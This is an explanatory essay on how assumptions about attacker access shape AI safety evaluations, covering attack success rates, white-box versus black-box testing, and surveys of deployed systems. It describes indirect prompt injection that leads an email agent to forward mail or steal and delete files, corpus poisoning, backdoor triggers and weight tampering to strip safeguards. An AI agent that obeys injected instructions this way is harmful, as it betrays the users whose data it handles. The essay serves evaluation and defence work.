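# How Assumptions About Attacker Access Shape the Results of AI Safety Evaluations

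## What an attacker can be assumed to see and change

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. They also filter what goes in and comes out, limit which files and tools the model can reach, and monitor accounts. To find out whether these safeguards hold, testers attack them and record how often they fail. The result depends as much on what the testers let the attacker do as on the system itself. A model that refuses harmful requests from someone using a chat window may quickly start to comply if that person can retrain it.

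A threat model sets out a test's assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) sorts goals into four kinds: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong or attacker-chosen output, extracting private information, and getting past restrictions to misuse it. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the model, its training and its defences. Access, which security researchers also call privilege, is what the attacker can see, query or change. Budget, which testers easily forget, is money, time, computing power, skill and the number of tries. NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

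*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the threat model for attacks made through prompts as a triple (s, D, C). The rule s decides which responses count as a success, D is the distribution of harmful requests the attacker might make, and C describes the conditions (constraints, resources and information). The attacker's goal is represented by s and D, and everything else by C. If any of the three changes, the test measures a different quantity, even if the report uses the same name for it.

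### An email assistant and the people who might attack it

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. It reads incoming mail, searches internal files and can send messages on an employee's behalf, which makes it an agent, a model that acts through tools. For each request, the software assembles one long text containing, in order, the system prompt (the developer's instructions), the employee's request, and any mail and files the software has fetched. The collection it fetches from is the retrieval corpus. NIST traces many weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Anyone who can get words into the text has some chance of steering the assistant. The model is only one part of the target. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, also count user interfaces, databases and processing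 modules as parts of the system, each with ordinary software flaws of its own.

The least obvious form of access requires no login. Anyone can send the company an email, and the assistant will read it. If the assistant obeys instructions in that email, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in outside content. The attacker only needs to be able to write or alter something the model will later process. The user is the victim in all of NIST's examples. NIST describes an injected message that makes an email assistant forward mail to the attacker's inbox, and another that makes it send similar malicious messages to every contact. One test task in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines stealing the five largest files in a user's cloud drive, deleting the originals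 and sending a ransom note.

An outside author may also be able to poison the corpus, which means placing documents in a retrieval corpus to change the system's answers. This requires write access to whatever the system indexes. Outsiders have that access if the assistant indexes incoming mail or a folder shared with suppliers, but not if it indexes only the staff handbook. The planted document doesn't have to contain an instruction, since a false account number for a supplier would be enough. The damage can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document, fetched during a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session.

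A chat user, here an employee or someone with an employee's password, can type to the assistant directly. In a jailbreak, the user's input gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a threatening letter. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides instructions that should rank above it. For example, the company's system prompt forbids opening payroll files, but the user persuades the assistant to open them. Both attacks require only the ability to send inputs, and the literature often doesn't distinguish them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, which it defines to include data theft and misuse of tools as well. The distinction matters when reading test results because a jailbreak defeats the model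 developer's training, while a direct injection may defeat only the deploying company's instructions.

Developers with API access reach a hosted model through a programming interface and write the system prompt themselves. An attacker with such an account cannot change the company's assistant, but can practice on the underlying model without the company's instructions. Such instructions can affect how a model responds. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, than through the API with no system prompt. API access can also differ between customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights, but the public gets extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, some of which can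 be relaxed for vetted customers. A contractor who writes the email assistant's system prompt is in a far stronger position than either kind of customer, and could instruct the assistant to copy outgoing mail to another address.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without seeing its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate type of access from slipping samples into someone else's fine-tuning data or editing weights by hand. A customer can use it for tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to remove safeguards. An outsider who does this gets a compliant private model that can write fraudulent mail to the company's staff, but the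 company's email assistant stays the same. A vendor the company hires to tune the assistant on old correspondence can alter the assistant itself.

An attacker who contributes training data has no direct access to the model, but puts material where a developer will collect it. NIST notes that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its pages. This can create a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an assistant might work normally until an incoming email contains a certain phrase. The attacker therefore usually needs access twice, once during training and once in use to supply the trigger, unless they can count on an innocent person to supply it. A supplier of a ready-made model can also plant a backdoor.

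Someone who holds the weights can run the model privately, with no account to ban and no limit on queries. They can also calculate how each change to the input shifts the output, and alter the model however they like. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its weights are publicly available to download. If the company built its assistant on such a model, an attacker can search a private copy for wording that the model obeys and then mail it to the assistant.

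Natanzi and Tang give the insider privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. An insider with this access may not need to attack the model. An administrator at the company could read what colleagues asked the assistant, rewrite its system prompt, or turn off a rule requiring a person to approve outgoing mail.

### White-box and black-box access

White-box access is full access to a model's weights and internal states. Black-box access is only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Published usage is looser, and differs on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data and can change the weights. NIST treats the white-box attacker as having complete knowledge, including of the training data, and lists the ability to change things separately. *SoK* (2026), a study of robustness to jailbreaks, gives its white-box attacker the parameters,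 gradients and architecture, but rules out the training data, fine-tuning, and pre-filling (writing the opening words of the model's answer). In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, white-box parameter access includes modifying the weights.

Black-box access varies as well. Some interfaces let the customer set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or return the probability of each word. *SoK* also allows its black-box attacker to use surrogate models, which makes transfer attacks possible. A transfer attack is developed on one model and used unchanged on another. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) leaves grey-box knowledge out of its formal model. An attacker may also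 know the defences, which is what cryptographers assume under Kerckhoffs's principle. An attack designed or tuned against the defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

### Why the positions do not form a ladder

The email assistant example shows that these attackers can't be ranked from weak to strong so that each can do everything the one below it can. The table assumes the simplest version of each position and covers only powers over the company's own deployed assistant.

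| Attacker | Query it | Plant text it will read | Write its system prompt | Read its weights | Change its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of an email | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Employee using the chat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside developer with an API account | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside fine-tuning customer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Contributor of training data | No | No | No | No | Indirectly |
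| Holder of a copy of the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the company hosts the model | If the company hosts the model |

An attacker who has the weights knows the most about the model but can't affect the assistant without another channel. Someone who sends an email can already act on the assistant while knowing almost nothing about the model, though they may not see what happened. An administrator may control every setting but still be unable to read the weights if an outside provider runs the model.

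A technically stronger attack also doesn't always take more effort to set up. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps the paths an attacker could take through a healthcare system. It points out that a white-box attack may first require breaking into infrastructure to learn the model's parameters, while an indirect injection may require only a compromised outside source. Real attackers can also combine positions. Natanzi and Tang sketch one who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain more access.

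### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its stated goal:

attack success rate = successes ÷ attempts (or test cases)

The same test results can give different attack success rates depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose a tester picks four things that a malicious email might get the assistant to do and tries each ten times. One works all ten times, two work once each, and one never works. The success rate per attempt is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the tester counts only the first try of each test case, the rate is one out of four, or 25%, provided that neither of the two that worked once did so on the first try. If a test case counts as a success when at least one of its ten tries works, the rate is three out of four, or 75%.

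If every try has the same chance p of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues work out a case with a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, which gives 98%. They chose 392 because of a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, while the second drew one. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier evaluation had reported 88% for its best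 jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but making many tries clearly produced much of the success that readers would credit to a clever attack.

Repeated attempts also raise success rates against newer systems, but by less than the formula predicts. CAISI ran five hijacking tasks against an agent based on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are lower probably because some cases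 are harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task and never on another, the average is 5%. A hundred attempts on each will almost surely break the first task but never the second, so the average levels off at 50%. Predicting the success rate over many attempts therefore requires knowing how single-attempt rates vary across cases, not just their average.

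When attackers make very many attempts, a model can look secure by its per-attempt rate and insecure by whether any attempt succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful hijack of each of 13 leading models, across more than 250,000 attempts. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, which ran the contest, gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model and puts the total at more than 272,000 attempts, or about 20,000 per model on average. Over 20,000 independent attempts, a model with a 1-in-5,000 chance of being hijacked on each one would have a 98% chance of being hijacked at least once.

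Somebody, or more often another model, must also judge each response, and judges err. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

where α is the true success rate. If α is 50%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also passes 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. In their example the same judge, equally accurate overall on a second system with the same α, produces 46%, because its mistakes there lean the other way. The second system looks safer and isn't.

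The most informative count depends on the attacker's position. An outsider can easily send the email assistant a hundred messages, so the success rate over many tries is realistic for that attacker. An employee whose chats the company monitors may get only a few tries before someone notices, and a person who plants text in a training set may wait months for a single result.

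## What follows in principle from giving an attacker more access

Testers rarely know which of these attackers a system will face, and long-standing advice in security is to assume a capable one. Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic version in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article about ciphers for the French army. His second requirement was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system here means the tables, code books and machines, but not the key, which correspondents agree on and can change. Many people have to hold this material, and any battle one of them fights in could expose it. He condemned the army's code dictionary on that ground alone. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system", according to Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

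Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. A tester should assume that even an attacker with only black-box access knows how the defence works. The defender may keep some secrets, provided they are easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By this standard, the wording of the email assistant's system prompt is a poor secret, since a user may get the model to repeat it.

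Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open whether to assume that the attacker has the weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, like a key, and away from the many people whose access worried Kerckhoffs, but replacing them after a leak means training another model, which makes them more like the code book. Carlini and colleagues go beyond the principle and deal only with white-box tests, because they hold that a system that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, while the reverse isn't true.

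### The inclusion argument

Suppose access B includes access A, so that an attacker with B can do everything an attacker with A can do, and perhaps more. Let S\*(A) be the highest success rate that any attack using only A could reach, for a given system, goal and budget. Then

S\*(A) ≤ S\*(B)

This holds because an attacker with B can ignore the extra access and use whichever attack reaches S\*(A). So if the best possible attack under B succeeds 3% of the time, no attack under A can succeed more often.

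In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list the techniques that each kind of access permits. An auditor with white-box access, who can query a model and also holds its weights, can do everything a black-box auditor can, including manual attacks and transfer attacks. They can also fine-tune the model and study its internal activations. White-box access does not include what Casper, Kolt and colleagues call outside-the-box information, such as training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

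*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) defines this ordering precisely for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. One source of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. An attacker with the model can compute its score for each label, and one who sees the scores can pick out the top label, but neither can efficiently compute the weights from the top label alone. The result is a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. For example, an attacker who has the training data and one who can query the model each have information the other can't derive. One kind of information can also substitute for another. In the paper's survey of published attacks, attackers who knew little about the target model but had information about its training data or training process did almost as well as those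 who knew the model.

The inequality applies only when one attacker's access includes the other's, so it cannot be used to compare the email sender with the holder of a copied model. It also requires everything else to stay fixed, and extra access can bring disadvantages. An attacker who spends the whole budget on stealing weights has nothing left for the attack itself, and a company may watch an employee with special permissions more closely than other employees. The proof no longer applies in these cases because the attacker cannot escape the disadvantages by ignoring the extra access.

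### What a measured rate shows

Nobody observes S\*. Testers try some attacks and report the rate of the best one they found. Call that measured rate M. The attack they found is one of the possible attacks, so

M(A) ≤ S\*(A)

This bound assumes an accurate judge and enough test cases, since a lenient judge or a lucky sample can push M above the true figure. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states the same bound for image classifiers and calls the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity". A system with high obscurity has many weaknesses that the tester's attack misses. One defence examined in the paper left a classifier 75% accurate under the original style of evaluation but 0% accurate under the paper's stronger search.

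Putting the inequalities together gives

M(A) ≤ S\*(A) ≤ S\*(B) and M(B) ≤ S\*(B)

These inequalities do not link M(B) to S\*(A). Suppose testers who have the weights break a model on 10% of test cases, while a patient chat user could break it on 40%. This is consistent with the inequalities, because the best white-box rate is then at least 40% and the testers fell short of it. A low white-box result therefore puts no strict ceiling on what a chat user can do. Only a proven upper bound on S\*(B), or a search good enough to come close to S\*(B), would provide one.

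The table lists the four possible results for two attackers, one who can only use the chat and one who also has the weights.

| Test result | What it implies for chat access alone | What it implies for chat access plus weights |
|---|---|---|
| High rate using the chat alone | Can succeed at least this often | Can succeed at least this often |
| High rate using the weights | Nothing | Can succeed at least this often |
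| Low rate using the chat alone | Probably hard to attack, if the search was good | Nothing |
| Low rate using the weights | Probably hard to attack, if the search was good | Probably hard to attack, if the search was good |

A high attack success rate is stronger evidence than a low one, because a working attack shows that the system is vulnerable, while a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. A high rate under weak access is the worst result for a developer, because it applies to everyone with at least that much access.

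A low attack success rate under weak access is the least informative result. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector meant to catch doctored images of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of images from an attacker who didn't know it was there. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, but had to alter the images about 10% more on average than was needed to fool an undefended classifier.

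The bottom row causes the most confusion. Carlini and Wagner write that if a white-box attack has failed, a black-box attack will fail as well. That is true of the best possible attacks, but it may not hold for a particular pair. White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, which is calculated from the weights and shows which small change to the input would help the attacker most. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the weaknesses, so black-box attacks that don't use it often do better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats that result as a symptom of a spoiled gradient. Black-box search also did better in an experiment on planted content. When a black-box attack does better, the tester should conclude that the white-box search was poor. Carlini and colleagues recommend running gradient-free attacks partly to check for this.

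The problem is worse with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that white-box optimisation once found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, whereas human experts often find the best attacks on language models. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is a poor guide to rewriting a sentence. Harmfulness is also not a quantity that a program can easily maximise. A low white-box success rate on a language model may therefore mean only that the algorithm is weak. To weigh such a result, a reader needs to know who searched for attacks, by what methods and for how long. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive on language models, but argue for using both kinds because white-box algorithms find apparent gibberish that no person would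 think to try.

### Testing beyond the expected attack

If a measured failure rate is only as reliable as the search for failures, a tester might want more access than any expected attacker would have, to search better. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Someone who searches deliberately and can see how close each input comes to causing the failure may find it quickly.

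Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, extend this to models that the public will reach only through a chat window. They propose that testers also tamper with the weights and activations, a practice sometimes called generalised adversarial testing. They compare this to structural engineering, where builders design for several times the load they expect. No one can try every prompt, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than particles in the known universe. Casper and colleagues add that some failures may be easier to find in a model's activations, because it represents some concepts more abstractly there than in its input. Activations also vary continuously, unlike tokens, so testers can use gradients to search them. If a tester can't bring out a behaviour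 even by changing the activations directly, it is less likely that any prompt would.

Inclusion holds here as well, because a tester who may alter the model may also leave it alone and just prompt it. But S\*(B) can be so high that it reveals little about S\*(A). An engineer who tests a floor at three times its expected load knows the safety margin, but nobody has an equivalent number for the gap between prompting a model and retraining it. A successful tampering attack also doesn't prove that any prompt would work on the original model. In tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and on 60 of 65 when the tests used a separate attack from the UK AI Security Institute. That supports treating tampering results as cautious estimates for those models. But if nearly every model fails once testers may retrain it, a simple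 pass or fail can't help anyone choose the safer model for a chat service, though the amount of tampering needed might.

### The case for realistic attackers

An attacker with no limits can defeat almost any defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) considers white-box tests the most accurate measure of a defence, but it regards unconstrained attackers as more useful for sanity checks than as realistic threat models. Carlini and colleagues also insist on limits, because an attacker who may do anything could plant a backdoor or flip bits in the weights, and no defence against malicious inputs would survive that.

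Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic argument. They measure exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and compare it with the price of defence, which includes lost accuracy. In their example a model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. If every error costs the same, a hardened version is worth having only if its accuracy stays above

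95% − (95% × 1%) = 94.05%

A defence that lowers accuracy by more than about one percentage point then does more damage than the attacks it prevents, even before counting the cost of training it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary mistakes and successful attacks cost the same. Raff and colleagues note that a customer wrongly granted a loan may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money beyond the reach of the courts. They also expect fewer attempts to fool a model that a company uses internally than one that screens customers for fraud, because attackers have less motive.

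Raff and colleagues also object that some attacks assume the attacker already has the control the attack is meant to gain. For example, researchers have described a white-box attacker who subtly alters a medical scan so that a classifier misreads it as cancer. Someone who could get into the hospital's systems and do that undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Raff and colleagues argue that white-box access usually follows a break-in, so a hardened model is a second line of defence at best.

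This is a good objection when the attacker's starting access already covers what they want, as it does for the email assistant's administrator. It fails when anyone can get the access, or when the attacker wants something the access doesn't cover. Raff and colleagues allow an exception for software that ships to its users, citing the antivirus product Cylance, from which researchers learned enough to make malicious files pass as harmless. The objection also fails for open-weight models, since an attacker can use a downloaded copy to get at the correspondence of a company that built its assistant on the same model. Theft can have a similar effect, since one intruder who publishes stolen weights gives everybody white-box access.

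Raff and colleagues judge the probability of white-box attacks to be near zero, with few observed cases to go on. Their 2023 case studies mostly cover systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition. But for an open-weight language model, the probability that some attacker has the weights is close to one.

Cost is a weaker reason for assuming a limited attacker when the attacker only has to pay for computing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give their attackers large computing resources whatever their access. They accept that many real systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) can break in 24 hours has no such protection. In 1883, Kerckhoffs responded to a similar argument from some authorities,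 who held that a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough because battlefield orders need to stay secret only that long. He replied that some messages must stay secret for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve the city, and that whoever breaks one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. The same applies to a jailbreak that works for many requests, because after one person pays to find it, others can reuse it for free.

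The reply covers little besides computing. It gives no reason to think that attackers can obtain a closed model's weights, or that they have a motive. A day of computing will still deter a casual user, and Nasr and colleagues state that they did not aim to measure how hard a defence is to break. Developers can also make attacks harder by stacking several defences and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that this has protected users, but warn that it also keeps outsiders from testing the defences rigorously, so safety may appear to improve while becoming harder to understand.

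### Counting attackers as well as rates

The advocates of strong attackers are mainly asking whether a defence can fail, and the advocates of realistic ones how much harm to expect. The expected number of successes depends on how many attackers have each kind of access and how often each kind succeeds:

expected successes = Σ (number of attackers with access *a* × their success rate)

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds of access. Take an invented population of 1,000 people who want a model's help with fraud. Of these, 980 can only use the chat, and 2% of them succeed. The other 20 hold the weights, and 95% of them succeed. The sum is

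(980 × 0.02) + (20 × 0.95) = 19.6 + 19 = 38.6

so about 39 people succeed. An analyst who applied the 95% rate to everyone would predict 950, about 25 times too many. Applying the 2% rate to everyone gives 20, about half the right number. The people with the weights are only one attacker in fifty, yet they account for nearly half of the successes.

If 500 people held the weights, with the model and both test results unchanged, the sum would be 10 + 475, or 485. The analyst who uses only the white-box rate would still predict 950, which is too high by a factor of two. The one who uses only the chat rate would still predict 20, which is too low by a factor of 24.

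Estimating how many attackers have each kind of access therefore matters as much as estimating their success rates. Each person who moves from the chat to the weights adds 0.93 expected successes, so miscounting the weight holders by ten shifts the expected total by about nine, while halving the chat success rate would shift it by about ten. The mix can also change, because if a developer makes the chat harder to abuse while a comparable open-weight model is available to download, some of the 980 chat users will switch to it.

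The rates in the sum are those that actual attackers reach, which are not the same as S\*. The rate that a professional red team (a group hired to attack a system) finds may underestimate what the best possible attack would achieve and overestimate what most fraudsters will achieve.

Successes can also differ in harm, so an analyst can follow Raff and colleagues and multiply each term by the harm a success causes. If a success with the weights does ten times the damage of one through the chat, perhaps because nobody can close the attacker's account, the 20 weight holders cause about 91% of the total harm.

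### Repeated tries

By the earlier formula for repeated independent tries, a 0.5% chance per try becomes

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

after 100 tries. More tries can matter as much as more access. Suppose the 2% in the fraud example were the chance per try, and each of the 980 chat users made 100 independent tries. About 87% of them would succeed, or 850 people, far more than the 20 with the weights could add.

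Tries are seldom independent, however, so real success rates can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. They are lower when test cases vary in difficulty. They are also lower when an attacker repeats the same prompt and the model's output has no randomness, because a hundred tries then amount to one. A provider that notices the attempts may ban the account or patch the weakness, which makes later tries less likely to work. Real rates can be higher when an attacker learns from each refusal, because the fiftieth try is then better than the first.

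Success can also spread between attackers, as it does between Kerckhoffs's messages when they share a key. If the 980 chat users succeed or fail independently, a 2% success rate gives about 20 successes on average, and the number will rarely fall outside 10 to 30. If there is instead a 2% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, and nobody succeeds otherwise, the expected number is still about 20, but the actual number is either zero or 980.

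## What published studies assume and what deployed systems allow

To estimate how many attackers have each kind of access, an analyst first has to know what deployed systems let outsiders do. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about this between April and July 2023. They compared the answers with the access that published attacks of six types require: poisoning (corrupting training data so that the model gets worse), backdoors, evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it), copying a model by querying it, and two ways of inferring facts about its training data. The survey did not cover jailbreaks or prompt injection, so it reflects an earlier period, when security researchers worked mainly on classifiers.

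### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media, Slack groups and LinkedIn, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Just over half of the participants had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Participants answered about one project of their choice, stating whether a third party could see its training data, submit inputs, see the outputs or get the weights.

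Of the 271 participants, 32.8% let third parties query the model and see its outputs, 25.1% gave them no access, 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the results, and 1.8% gave them full access. These percentages include the quarter of participants who skipped at least one of the four questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% allowed queries and outputs, and a third allowed no access.

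White-box evasion requires the model's weights as well as the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of participants described a system that gave outsiders both. Black-box evasion doesn't require the weights, and 34.6% of systems met its conditions, about eight times as many.

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed.

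| Queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-copying papers needing this many | Participants whose system allowed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | About 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | About 16% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do. Their figures support a narrower claim about queries. Deployed systems tended to allow either almost unlimited queries or almost none, while most papers assumed a number in between. But an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows a million. They acknowledge this and count 28.8% of systems as open to such an attack.

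The mismatch is larger for training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in the comparison, 13 assumed that the attacker controlled 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10 to 30%, and the rest assumed less. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data, and 4.7% said that third parties could also submit inputs, which a backdoor attacker usually needs to do.

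That 4.7% leaves out two other routes of attack. An outsider who can't alter a company's dataset directly may still be able to alter the public sources it draws on. Among participants with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had made, which gives the supplier a chance to plant a backdoor without seeing the company's data. For language models, the percentage of data poisoned may also be the wrong measure, since later experiments found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to work, however large the training set.

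Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about six percentage points. That calculation is meant for a random sample, but the participants were volunteers from contacts and online groups. They could report only the access routes they knew about, so real exposure may have been higher. The researchers also grouped clients with employees rather than third parties, so a system that participants described as closed to outsiders could still have had thousands of paying users. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give measurably less access than the others, so a closed system was not necessarily a deliberate precaution.

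The spread of AI agents raises a bigger doubt. Someone running the email assistant from the earlier example could truthfully have answered that no third party could query the model, because only staff can log in. Yet anyone who emails the company writes part of the model's input. No later survey appears to have measured how many deployed agents read text from strangers. Analysts would need that number to estimate exposure to indirect prompt injection.

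### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Doubts about the academic assumptions predate the survey. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), most researchers called a network robust if it still classified a certain share of altered test inputs correctly, and it was unclear how this threat model applied to real deployments. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Anderson counted more than 2,300 papers on attacking machine learning published over six years. In a survey he cited, almost 90% of the companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

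The best-known version of the argument came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany in July 2022. Kathrin Grosse opened the seminar with results from an earlier survey of practitioners, and some attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) then looked for evidence of this. Whether attackers compute gradients depends partly on access, because they need the model's weights or a similar model to do so.

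Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from inputs optimised to fool a model. A cybersecurity company then gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector was uncertain about. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

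Both searches could easily have missed gradient attacks. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The company's sample contained pages near the detector's borderline, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimised well enough to pass as clearly harmless. The researchers end their presentation by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

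Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger argument about the money and effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, the first of which blocked attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries. The filter did not give immediate verdicts, and a spammer had to get past every layer. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, and both relied only on their own expertise, so the number of queries does not measure the human effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a financial cost, and none measured the human effort. They recommend threat models that describe the whole system and count people's time.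 They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

Researchers still argue that evasion attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), the main obstacle is that outsiders can't see the detector's decisions. Attackers therefore can't learn from its responses, and must either change traffic blindly or transfer attacks from a model trained on similar data. In the paper's experiments, regularly retraining the detector on new data also weakened gradient-based attacks, even though the training included no examples of them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most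 defences against gradient-based attacks in this field provide too little benefit to justify their cost.

An attacker can, however, search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same procedure as a gradient-based one, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. This attacker needs a way to tell which candidates work. An intrusion detector usually gives outsiders no such feedback, whereas a chatbot replies to every message. Restricted access therefore gives little reassurance about language models, where guessing takes little effort and often works.

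### What current studies assume

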